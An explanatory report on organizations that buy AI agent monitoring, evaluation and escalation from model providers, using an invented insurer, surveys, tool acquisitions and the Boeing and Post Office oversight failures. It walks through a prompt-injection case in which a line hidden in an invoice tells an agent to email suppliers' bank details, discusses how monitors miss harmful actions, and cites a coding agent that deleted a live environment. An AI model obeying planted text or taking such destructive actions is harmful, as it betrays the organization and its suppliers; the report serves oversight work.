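# Buying AI agent oversight from the model provider: what organizations lose and how to keep or rebuild it

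## Monitoring, evaluation and escalation for AI agents, and who supplies the tools

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, an email account or a database. The provider is the company that makes the underlying model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deploying organization is the company or public body that runs the agent in its own work and is responsible for the agent's actions. Overseeing an agent means finding out what it does, judging whether those actions are acceptable and stopping the agent when they are not. Monitoring tools record and check the agent's actions while it works. Evaluation tools test how it behaves in planned situations, mostly before anyone relies on it. Escalation means passing a flagged action to someone with the authority to stop it, reverse it or report it.

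Organizations that deploy AI agents increasingly get these tools from the model provider. The provider is an attractive source because it knows the model better than anyone else, but the organization then depends on the company that sold it the agent to learn whether the agent is doing harm.

### One task from instruction to result

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts department asks an agent to find every supplier invoice the company paid twice last quarter and draft a refund request for each. The agent's model receives this instruction with a list of the tools it may use, here a payments database, a folder of scanned invoices and an email account. To use a tool, the model writes text in a fixed format that names the tool and what to do with it, such as a database query. Ordinary software around the model, not the model itself, runs the query and adds the result to the text the model reads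 next. The model then writes another call, and the loop repeats, perhaps eighty times, until the model outputs a finished list of refund requests.

Oversight relies on that loop because every action passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, and that software can copy, hold or refuse the action.

In the simplest form of monitoring, software logs each call and its result. Nobody in accounts will read eighty entries per task, so the organization adds a monitor, which is software, usually another AI model, that reads the agent's actions and flags or blocks harmful ones. Suppose a fraudster carries out an attack called prompt injection by hiding a line of text in a scanned invoice that instructs any AI reading it to email the suppliers' bank details to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, its next call is an email with an attachment to an unfamiliar domain.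 The monitor gives that call a suspicion score, say 0.9 out of 1, and the software responds according to preset thresholds. It might block the email if the score is above 0.8, or send it and raise an alert if the score is between 0.5 and 0.8. A monitor that blocks actions must be fast because it has to assess each one before it happens. One that only raises alerts can take longer, but the bank details will already have been sent.

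Escalation starts when a person receives the alert. That person has to open the log, understand why the score was high, pause the agent and decide whether the other refund requests from the same run can still go out. The result is a stop, a reversal or a report to the bank and the suppliers. None of this happens if the alert goes to a mailbox nobody watches. Software cannot decide who should act, and many organizations have not decided either. In a survey of 919 people leading work on agents, Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that 45% lacked clear rules for when an agent may act alone and when a human must step in. Dynatrace has a commercial interest in that finding, though it is not an obvious advertisement for its products, since no monitoring product supplies those rules.

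Evaluation mostly happens before the agent handles real invoices. The team might build two hundred fake invoices, plant instructions in twenty, run the agent on all of them and count how often it ignores the planted text. A score of eighteen out of twenty applies only to those cases and that version of the model, so the team needs to rerun the test whenever the agent gets a new model or tool. The team can also use the same invoices to test the monitor, by counting how many of the agent's bad emails it lets through.

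Overseeing an AI agent requires someone to decide what to log, what counts as suspicious, where to set the threshold, which cases to test, and whom to alert. An organization that buys a tool leaves some of these decisions to the seller. Which ones varies a good deal between products, and buyers can easily fail to notice.

### Four kinds of supplier

A provider that sells oversight tools knows things about its model that nobody else does. It trained the model, has seen how it fails across many customers, and may have access to its intermediate reasoning, which some providers show customers only in summary.

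Cloud platforms such as those run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell logging and filtering tools, alongside the computing power they rent out and the models they host from several providers. A single tool can monitor agents built on different companies' models. The platforms' independence from model providers varies. Google makes its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft have both invested large sums in companies that do.

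An independent vendor sells the oversight tool but not the model that the agent runs on. These firms usually call their trade "observability", a term from software operations for recording enough of a system's behavior to explain its faults. Lin's *Splunk Observability + Galileo* describes a typical product, Galileo, which displays every agent, tool call and handoff alongside measures of quality and cost, and intercepts harmful inputs and outputs in under 200 milliseconds. Galileo does the scoring with Luna-2, its own family of small language models, so customers don't have to pay a provider for a large model to do it. Lin works for Splunk, which sells the product, and the claim that continuous scoring "eliminates blind spots" is marketing, since a monitor can score every action and still rate a harmful one as low-risk. Still, the design shows that a competent monitor need not come from the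 company that made the agent's model.

Finally, an organization can assemble its own tools from open-source software, meaning code that anyone may inspect, run and change. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares sixteen products for red teaming, which is testing by deliberate attack, and ten of them are open source. Open-source tools can also come from AI providers. Microsoft publishes PyRIT, the chip maker NVIDIA publishes garak, the Chinese technology company Tencent publishes A.I.G, and the most popular entry, Promptfoo, belongs to OpenAI. Only a few come from bodies with no AI products to sell, such as AgentDojo from the university ETH Zurich and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. All of these tools take staff time to run, but running them is also how the organization learns what its agents do.

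### What one provider offers

OpenAI, for example, has products for all three functions. For evaluation, it now directs customers to Promptfoo, a command-line program and code library. The user writes a configuration file that lists the prompts, the model to test, the test cases, and the rules for passing, called assertions. One command runs the tests and another opens the results. A team can keep the file with its code and rerun the tests automatically whenever the code changes.

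OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has supported monitoring since its release in March 2025 by recording a trace of each run. The trace lists the model's outputs and tool calls in order and goes by default to a dashboard that OpenAI hosts. The library also handles part of escalation. A developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the run then pauses before the agent uses that tool until someone accepts or rejects the call. Some newer products give this decision to a second model. With the Agents SDK, the deploying organization still has to supply a person who understands the request and is free to refuse it.

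Until this autumn, OpenAI's main evaluation product was Evals, which ran on OpenAI's own platform. Customers could also use it to test other companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Evals down on November 30 and named Promptfoo as the replacement. Agent Builder, OpenAI's visual tool for designing agents, had the same shutdown date.

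How hard the move is depends on what customers had kept for themselves. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells them to recreate each evaluation by hand. It warns that scores based on similarity may differ in the new system, and that customers should check any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially one that uses a language model as the judge. The new runs are also separate from the old ones, so a team that wants to know whether its agent has got worse since spring has to work out whether scores from the two systems are comparable. On OpenAI's user forum, cboisen asked in *Deprecation notice* where to find a button to export the old tests ready to run, after failing to find one in the interface. Teams that had written down what each test was for and what a pass meant had a tedious week, but the job was harder for teams that had only ever looked at the dashboard, and they might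 not have known it. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, notes that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than one that failed, because the release software may still show a green light.

The replacement is nevertheless more portable than the original, because a configuration file on the customer's own machine is easier to move than a record in OpenAI's dashboard. In this case, a provider's purchase of an independent tool left customers with more control than the provider's earlier product did, contrary to what a simple account of capture would predict.

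### Who bought the independent tools

Promptfoo was one of several independent toolmakers to change hands in 2025 and 2026. Two of the others also went to model providers. Humanloop, which made evaluation software, closed its product in 2025 when its team joined Anthropic. That September, OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, whose tools let a company test product changes on some of its users. Statsig is an oversight tool only in a loose sense, because its customers mostly use it to learn which version of a feature people prefer.

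The remaining buyers sell infrastructure. ClickHouse (2026), a database company, announced in January that it had acquired Langfuse, an open-source platform for recording and evaluating what language models do. Cisco, the network equipment maker that owns Splunk, announced plans to buy Galileo, and Lin has since confirmed that the purchase is complete. Dynatrace (2026) agreed on August 13 to buy Arize, which makes software for tracing and evaluating agents, for $915 million, about $815 million of it in cash. Daws (2026) reported on October 2 that the deal had closed. Security companies are buying as well. Agent Security Index lists the red-teaming firm SPLX under Zscaler, and notes a deal between CrowdStrike and a similar firm, Dreadnode, that had not closed by early November.

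ClickHouse, Cisco and Dynatrace do not make frontier models, the most capable models of their day, on which most commercial agents run. Their acquisitions consolidate the market, leaving fewer and larger sellers that fold the tools into bigger packages. This can raise prices or push a product toward the needs of the acquirer's existing customers. Dynatrace, for instance, wants to combine agent evaluation with its monitoring of servers and applications, on the grounds that the cause of a fault can lie anywhere from the prompt to the hardware. Ownership by a model provider is a separate problem because it gives the company whose model is being tested a say in how the test works. Customers who chose Promptfoo because no model maker owned it lost that independence when it was sold, whereas customers who chose Arize for the same reason kept it.

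In March, OpenAI (2026) attributed its purchase of Promptfoo to demand from businesses, arguing that companies putting agents into real work need systematic ways to test them, find risks before release and keep records for oversight and accountability. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into OpenAI Frontier, its platform for building and running what it calls AI coworkers. The platform would include automated attack testing as standard, along with reports documenting the tests and tracking changes over time. Promptfoo had 23 employees and customers at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, cited access to research inside the model company as a reason to sell, a real benefit that no independent owner could have offered.

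Both companies said that the open-source project would continue, and Webster and D'Angelo added that it would keep supporting many providers' models. Both commitments have held so far. Promptfoo's project page describes it as part of OpenAI, still under the MIT license, and able to compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock service and others. On November 9, eight months after the announcement, Agent Security Index found the same license in place and a release only two weeks old. The MIT license strengthens the promise to continue the project because it lets anyone copy the published code, change it and keep developing it without OpenAI.

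The promise covers only the open-source project, and OpenAI has made no similar commitment for what it builds into OpenAI Frontier. A license also cannot oblige anyone to keep writing new attacks, or to write the ones that would reveal the most embarrassing flaws in the owner's models. Promptfoo advertises that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine and that prompts never leave it, but a test of a hosted model has to send its prompts to that model's provider. Agent Security Index also reports that the free edition is limited to 10,000 probes, or test attacks, a month. A monthly limit is odd for software that runs only on the customer's computer, so a buyer would do well to find out which functions call a service that OpenAI operates. None of this suggests bad faith, and eight months is a short time in which to test such a promise.

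### The hollow state and the smart buyer

In public administration, a "hollow state" is a government that delivers its services through contractors and may no longer have the skill to direct or judge them. The condition has a long history in public contracting and can arise without anyone acting badly. The contractor does the work well, the officials who used to do it retire or move on, and their successors learn about the service from the contractor's reports. When the contract comes up for renewal, the people writing it have to ask the contractor what it should contain. Organizations that buy oversight of their AI agents face a similar danger, but most have run agents for only a year or two and never had a department that was good at watching them. For many, the greater risk is that they never acquire the skill, rather than that they lose it.

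A smart buyer, by contrast, is an organization that keeps enough skill to specify, test and reject what it buys. UK nuclear regulation uses the term "intelligent customer" for much the same thing. A smart buyer doesn't need to be able to build the product. The accounts department in the example above could buy its monitor from the provider and still write down which actions the monitor must catch, plant a few fraudulent invoices each month to test it, read the raw log when the dashboard looks wrong, and switch the agent off over the provider's objections. This requires oversight competence, which means having the staff, skill, records and authority to detect, judge and stop harmful agent behavior without relying on the provider's word.

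It is harder to say whether an organization that buys most of its agent oversight from the model provider can still judge what it is buying. A purchased monitor may free scarce specialists to investigate difficult cases, and an organization with no monitor at all is in no position to judge one. But people learn to recognize bad actions largely by reviewing many actions, and the monitor takes over that work.

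## Checking what the organization can still oversee without the provider

An organization can find out how much of its oversight depends on the provider by drawing up an inventory. The inventory treats monitoring, evaluation and escalation separately, because a company can write excellent tests and still have nobody who can switch an agent off at night. For each function, staff answer six questions:

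- Who defines harm, by writing the rules a monitor applies, the pass mark for a test or the list of actions someone must report?
- Who holds the raw record, meaning the full log of calls and results rather than a score or summary?
- Who runs the check?
- Who can read the result and reproduce it from the raw record?
- Who hears first when something goes wrong?
- Who can stop the agent?

US insurance regulators have been trying out a form with a similar purpose through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The law firm Fenwick describes a 12-state pilot planned for March to September 2026, with exhibits on how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, which systems are high-risk and what data they take in. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to list each system as in-house, vendor-provided or hybrid.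 The hybrid label would cover both an insurer that writes its own tests but never sees a raw log and one that keeps every log but tests nothing.

### Grading the answers

Each answer gets one of three grades, and the grade depends on what staff have recently done.

An answer is *independent* if the organization's own people do the work, with records and tools they could still use if the provider closed the account. The evidence is a dated example from the past few months, such as a log they read, a test they ran or an agent they stopped.

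The organization is *dependent but able to check* if the provider does the work and staff have compared the result with something the provider did not produce. This could be the payments ledger, a colleague's reading of randomly chosen tasks, or a seeded case, which is a simulated harmful action that staff plant to test whether the monitor catches it. The evidence is the comparison, including any disagreements and what staff did about them.

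Everything else is graded *dependent without the means to check*. This is the starting grade, and it includes even work that staff feel sure they could do if they had to.

A written policy receives no grade, because organizations adopt policies much more often than they test them. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) covers 93 health insurers that answered regulators from 16 US states. Nearly 92% said they had governance principles modeled on the NAIC's, but 59 insurers said they audited their models and 25 said they did not. The professional association ISACA polled IT auditors, security staff and others across many industries. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (ISACA, 2026) reports that 38% of organizations have a formal, comprehensive AI policy. A later summary of the poll (ISACA, 2026)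 reports that only 12% have a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and test it regularly.

Like test scores, this evidence expires when the agent gets a new model or tool. It also expires when the one engineer who knew how to make the comparison leaves.

Few organizations need to be independent of the provider for every oversight function. A firm that buys its monitor and checks it well is better placed than one that runs its own and never tests it. A buyer should worry when nobody can produce any evidence about an important function.

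### An invented insurer

The insurer in this example and all its figures are invented. Its agents do 100,000 tasks a month, reading claim forms, checking cover, writing to customers and approving small payments. Fifty of those tasks contain a seriously harmful action, such as paying a fraudster or sending medical records to the wrong person. The provider's monitor flags 1,000 tasks, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones.

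The monitor therefore lets through 10 of the 50 harmful actions, a miss rate of 20%. It also raises 960 false alarms, 24 for every harmful action it catches. If staff spend five minutes on each flagged task, the reviews take about 83 hours a month, roughly half of one person's job.

The insurer cannot see the 20% of harmful tasks that the monitor missed. Its staff know that the monitor flagged 1,000 tasks and that 40 of them proved harmful. The ten it missed are among the 99,000 tasks it passed, or one in 9,900. The dashboard would look the same if the monitor had missed none or a hundred.

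One way to find missed cases is to read a random sample of the passed tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that do something similar. They use a second model to score an agent's outputs, send the low-confidence ones to experts and have people review a random share of the rest. This works for common errors but poorly for rare ones. A reviewer who read 200 of the insurer's passed tasks each month would have about a 2% chance of finding a missed case in any given month, or roughly one every four years. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a month, staff would have to read about 25,600 tasks, enough work for 13 people. Seeded cases take much less staff time because staff know in advance where the harm is.

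Complaints will reveal some misses, but slowly. Pan and colleagues found that teams building agents for insurance work got feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or hold-ups in approving patients' treatment.

### A day without the dashboard

A withdrawal exercise tests the abilities listed in the organization's inventory, because people filling one in at their desks can easily list abilities that nobody has used. For one day, staff work without the provider's dashboard and rely on records and controls that the organization holds itself. The monitor keeps running, since switching it off would put customers at risk, and one colleague outside the exercise watches for serious alerts.

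The day is too short to measure a miss rate, because only one or two of the about 3,300 tasks the insurer's agents do each day are harmful. The exercise shows whether people can do the work, so the organizers choose the cases beforehand.

Staff first reconstruct what an agent did in ten of the previous month's tasks, which someone outside the team picks at random. They have to establish what the agent read, what it changed and in what order. The organizers time how long staff take to obtain the raw record and then to finish the account. The next day, the organizers compare the account with the provider's log and the organization's own ledger. Staff fail if they needed the provider's help, missed a step that moved money or data, or gave an account that contradicts the ledger. The insurer's staff had the logs within 25 minutes, but they worked from a nightly copy that contained the agent's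 calls and not the documents it had read. In three of the ten tasks, they could see that the agent had made a payment but couldn't tell whether a genuine claim or an instruction hidden in the paperwork had prompted it.

Next, two reviewers separately judge a disputed action without seeing the monitor's score and write down their reasons, while the organizers time each verdict. Staff fail if the verdict comes too late to reverse the action, or if the reviewers disagree and the organization has no rule of its own to settle the matter. The insurer's agent had paid a $6,400 claim because a broker's email said the customer had renewed the policy. One supervisor found the payment acceptable and the other called it a serious error. The insurer had never decided whether an email counts as proof of cover, and both supervisors had normally gone along with the monitor's score.

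Finally, staff stop an agent by cutting its access to the organization's systems, without using the provider's pause button. They measure the time from the decision to the agent's last action in the organization's own records, because an agent may finish queued work after someone gives the order. The time limit depends on how quickly harm becomes hard to reverse. The insurer's bank sends payments every hour, so the insurer set a limit of one hour. Stopping the agent took two hours and ten minutes because the only administrator who could revoke its access was traveling. At their usual pace, the agents would have completed about 300 more tasks in that time.

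Many organizations are only guessing at this figure. In an early release from its poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 32% of respondents believed their organization could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, and 56% did not know how long it would take. Only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organization tested regularly, so at least a fifth of respondents believed their organization could halt a system within an hour even though it had no such process.

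A quick stop may also come too late. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Stopping the agent after the deletion would have prevented little of the damage. The exercise should therefore end with staff listing the agent's half-finished work and reversing at least one completed action.

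The table shows the insurer's inventory after the exercise. "Can check" and "cannot check" are short for the two dependent grades.

| Question | Monitoring | Evaluation | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines harm? | Cannot check: the provider, in scoring instructions that staff cannot see | Independent: claims staff write the cases and the pass mark | Independent: compliance staff keep the list of reportable actions and used it in September |
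| Who holds the raw record? | Cannot check: the provider; the insurer's copy lacks the documents the agent read | Independent: the insurer keeps every case and output | Independent: the insurer's case files hold each decision |
| Who runs the check? | Cannot check: the provider; staff read the flagged tasks but never test for misses | Can check: the provider's hosted tool; staff rescore 50 results a month by hand | Independent: claims supervisors |
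| Who can read and reproduce the result? | Cannot check: staff can read the score but not reproduce it | Independent: an engineer reran October's tests on the insurer's machines | Cannot check: without the monitor's score, supervisors disagreed and had no rule to apply |
| Who hears first? | Cannot check: the provider, if the monitor itself breaks down | Independent: the engineer who ran the test | Can check: the duty supervisor, through the provider's alerts, which staff compare weekly with complaints |
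| Who can stop the agent? | Can check: the provider's monitor blocks payments; staff compare its blocks with bank records | Independent: the engineer, who held back a new version in August | Cannot check: supervisors, through the provider's console; stopping the agent without it took too long |

Eight of the 18 answers are independent of the provider, but five of those concern evaluation, most of which happens before an agent handles real claims. Once the agents are at work, the insurer relies on the provider to notice harm and stop it in time. Several repairs take little work and don't require replacing the provider's monitor. The insurer can ask for a fuller nightly copy, decide whether a broker's email proves cover, and give a second administrator the right to revoke access.

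### Agents inside other companies' software

The hypothetical insurer can ask its own provider for better records, but it may have no relationship with the provider of an agent built into another vendor's product. Suppose the insurer's claims software adds an agent that sorts incoming letters and updates files. The software vendor chooses the model, writes the instructions and holds the logs. The insurer has no contract with the model's provider and may not even know which model the agent uses.

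Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. They treat embedded agents as a separate category because these leave different traces from agents an organization hosts itself. They also found that many of the most revealing traces, such as data on the model's operation and internal API logs, are proprietary. They were concerned with investigators who have no inside access, but the vendor's customers may not have much more.

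Customers can still see what an embedded agent does to systems they control. A mail server keeps the messages the agent sends, and a database can record each change it makes. The agent needs its own account, because if it uses an employee's login, nobody can later separate its actions from that person's. These records don't show what the agent read or why it acted. If the vendor also hosts the database, the customer may have no separate record, and most answers in the inventory will be "cannot check" unless the contract gives the customer a right to the logs.

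An embedded agent can also be hard to stop. If supervisors can stop it only by suspending the whole claims system, they will hesitate to do so. The withdrawal exercise should test whether staff can turn off the agent alone and whether they can process claims without it.

Insurers remain accountable for the outside AI systems they use. Coverager, a trade publication, notes that the NAIC's guidance on AI covers testing, audit rights and continued monitoring for these systems, and that insurers still have to explain how they use them. In the survey Humphreys reports, health insurers had developed only 10% of their models internally without third-party components, so this affects most of the industry.

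Hospitals are in a similar position. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes a 2025 survey answered by 2,203 hospitals. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 61% had tools from the vendor of their electronic records system, 85% had some from other outside developers, and 29% had developed some themselves. Among hospitals that used AI to write discharge summaries, 67% relied solely on the records vendor for this. Most of these tools are not agents, but hospitals acquire them in the same way.

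### What surveys show about in-house checks

The best figures on whether customers check AI inside a vendor's software also come from hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 survey funded by the US government and answered by 51% of hospitals. It covers predictive AI, which estimates such things as a patient's risk of readmission. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 80% had models from their records vendor, 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Customers evidently can check what a vendor supplies, although small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test for accuracy and bias. Predictions are easier to check than agents, however, because a hospital can compare them with what later happened, such as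 whether the patient was readmitted.

The most careful study of agents is by Pan and colleagues, who surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and analyzed 86 systems in use or on trial. Only 31 respondents answered the question about checking outputs, and 74% of their systems (about 23) relied on people to do it. In 20 separate case studies, 75% of the teams had no standard set of test cases with expected answers. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and their funders included Amazon, Google and IBM. They also studied teams that build agents, and 17 of the 20 case-study teams had written their own agent software. Organizations that buy finished agents probably have less in-house skill.

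The larger surveys come from companies that sell monitoring tools, including LangChain, Elastic and Cleanlab. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports on 1,340 people who responded in late 2025, 63% of them in technology and about half in firms with fewer than 100 people. Of the respondents, 89% had some way of observing their agents, 62% could trace individual steps, 52% ran tests before release and 37% evaluated agents in live use. Elastic found that only 8% of organizations had finished setting up monitoring for their own language-model applications, while another 77% were working on it or planning to. The two surveys asked different people about different things, but such a wide gap suggests that the results depend heavily on what counts as monitoring. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that many companies kept evaluation in-house to keep control of it, though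 the same teams admitted gaps in their evaluation.

None of these surveys shows how many organizations could reconstruct an agent's actions without the provider, or how many have measured their monitor's miss rate. An organization that uses only the provider's dashboard could truthfully report full monitoring in any of these surveys.

Regulators offer little evidence on this so far. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers and found that they relied heavily on outside suppliers for generative AI and that 49% had a dedicated AI policy. Having a policy doesn't show whether an insurer can check those suppliers. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses adoption figures from 2024 while regulators carry out a new survey. In mid-November, California's insurance department was still asking insurers how they use AI, according to Insurance Journal's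 *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

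## What happened when public bodies relied on suppliers for oversight

Governments bought services, and sometimes the checking of those services, long before anyone used AI agents. Since the early 1990s, scholars of public administration have debated whether this leaves the state unable to judge its suppliers. Official investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX and the UK Post Office show in unusual detail how two public bodies came to rely on what a supplier told them. Research on ordinary outsourcing, most of which never makes the news, gives a more favorable picture.

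### The hollow-state argument

In "The Hollowing Out of the State" (1994), the political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes described how British ministers were selling some government functions to private firms and moving others to semi-independent agencies, while the European Union took on more and new management rules narrowed what officials could decide. Rhodes feared that nobody would clearly answer for services split among so many bodies, and that central government would lose the ability to steer them. He based his argument on the pattern of reforms and did not measure whether officials had become worse at their jobs. In 2000, another political scientist, Ian Holliday, replied that the center of British government had grown stronger, and that a government can give work away without losing control of it.

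"Governing the Hollow State" (2000), by H. Brinton Milward and Keith Provan, drew on studies of mental health care in four US cities, where public money reached patients through networks of mostly nonprofit agencies. Patients fared better where one agency coordinated the network, the state controlled it directly and the arrangements stayed stable. A government could therefore work well through other organizations. The finding about stability complicates contracting, because frequent rebidding keeps suppliers competing but also breaks up working relationships. Four cities are too few to show how often contracts should be rebid.

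The idea of the smart buyer comes from Donald Kettl's *Sharing Power* (1993), which compared US programs ranging from routine support services to toxic waste cleanup and nuclear weapons plants. Contracting worked tolerably well when the government bought ordinary things from many sellers, but worse when there were few sellers and officials could not say exactly what they wanted. Kettl argues that a smart buyer has to know what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has received. Contracting out therefore requires more skill inside government, although officials may expect it to require less.

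The political scientist John DiIulio later argued that the federal government had lost that skill. In *The Government Reform Series*, Kamarck reviews his case that federal spending grew more than fivefold over several decades while the full-time civilian workforce stayed about the same size. The Department of Energy spends 90% of its budget on contracts. The government keeps no official count of contract employees, but estimates run as high as 7.6 million. DiIulio blames a series of failures on officials who are stretched too thin to hold contractors to account. Kamarck largely agrees, but points out that the internet also let agencies do more with the same staff, so the gap between spending and headcount overstates the problem.

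Public bodies can also reverse hollowing. Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner found in 2004 that US local governments often took services back from contractors. The US Coast Guard rebuilt its purchasing staff after letting contractors manage Deepwater, its program to replace ships and aircraft. Overall, the later research gives more support to Kettl's claim that contracting requires skill than to the fear that contracting inevitably destroys that skill.

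A buyer can overlook a supplier's mistakes because its staff lack access to the information they need or the skill to understand it. A conflict of interest can also give someone on either side a reason not to look for mistakes or not to disclose them. Each problem needs a different remedy. Training will not help staff who never see the record, and staff with a conflict of interest may not read it even if they have a full copy.

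### Boeing and the US aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets employees of aircraft manufacturers check much of a new design against the rules and approve it on the agency's behalf, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing pays the employees who do this work on its aircraft, much as companies pay their own auditors.

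The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to figures from the Department of Transportation's inspector general that World of Aviation reported. It is somewhat misleading to compare that number with Boeing's total of about 1,500 delegates, as critics often do. In *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA* (2020), a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, one contributor objected that the 1,500 worked across the whole company, that only a fraction dealt with the MAX, and that many did routine jobs such as approving paperwork. Another thought it more important that FAA staff did not directly supervise Boeing's delegates, whereas they did supervise engineers appointed individually under a separate system. The posts are anonymous, but they give a good reason not to judge oversight by a ratio of staff.

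The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. A false reading from a single sensor could activate it. The FAA certified the aircraft on March 8, 2017. In October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, and in March 2019, one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after takeoff. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

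The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, according to an inspector general's timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing had also made the software more powerful after flight tests in 2016, increasing the most it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. According to the timeline, Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing this change. The agency's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. FAA engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first learned how the whole system worked.

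The FAA did not focus on MCAS because it relied on Boeing to say which changes to the 737 MAX were significant, according to findings by the inspector general quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. This happened even though the FAA and Boeing had, in the inspector general's view, followed the established certification process, as AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports.

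Missing access best explains this failure, even though the FAA had the legal power to demand any document it wanted. The FAA had left Boeing to decide what deserved the agency's attention, and FAA engineers could not ask about a change they had not heard of.

The evidence that the FAA lacked skill is weaker. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA's limited involvement and poor awareness of MCAS had left it unable to assess Boeing's work independently. This finding suggests that the FAA's engineers lacked information more than skill. In December 2018, after examining MCAS, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left unfixed. The agency could evidently judge the danger once it had the facts, but it still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on a repair, and grounded it only after the second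 crash. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

Boeing's conflict of interest explains why some of the information never reached the FAA. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial. The inspector general had also found undue pressure on Boeing's delegates while the FAA was certifying the MAX, though Insurance Journal notes that none of those problems directly concerned work on the new aircraft. Other information was missing because Boeing's own managers did not fully understand MCAS, so even complete candor could not have supplied it. The House Committee on Transportation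 and Infrastructure found that the chief project engineer had approved the system without fully understanding it.

### Reforms after the crashes

When the FAA recertified the repaired 737 MAX in November 2020, it checked for itself whether the design changes met the rules, rather than leaving that to Boeing's delegates, according to HSToday. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when the MCAS flight-control software fails.

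That December, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and allows larger fines for putting undue pressure on delegates. Such cases had cost Boeing little. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two of them. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. But the summary of the inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, calls it unclear whether the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's delegates. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that the delegation program did not prevent delegates from having conflicting duties.

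The FAA also took over the final inspection of each finished Boeing MAX in 2019 and each 787 in 2022. After a panel flew off a MAX in midair in January 2024, the agency limited production. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA and Boeing did the inspections in alternate weeks from September 2025, and that the agency returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026 because the two had been reaching similar findings.

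Having Boeing and the FAA take turns inspecting aircraft was a sensible way to test the supplier before trusting it again, but it meant that they inspected different aircraft. Similar findings suggest that Boeing was not noticeably more lenient than the FAA, but they don't show how many defects both missed. The inspections also establish whether a particular aircraft is fit to fly, whereas the crashes came from a flaw in the approved design.

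### The Post Office and Fujitsu's Horizon system

The UK's government-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and ran the system. Postmasters run many branches under contract, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls in their accounts. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that Horizon could show losses that had never happened, and that some Fujitsu employees had known this before the launch.

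The Post Office nonetheless treated the figures as accurate. Between 2000 and 2013, it prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales based on Horizon data. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people across the UK, and the Post Office held thousands responsible for losses that were not real. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

Fujitsu also kept the audit record, a full keystroke-level log of what each branch had entered. Its contract required it to support prosecutions, a duty Fujitsu (2024) addressed in its submissions to the inquiry. The Post Office therefore depended on Fujitsu both for evidence against postmasters and for assurance that Fujitsu's system had produced it correctly.

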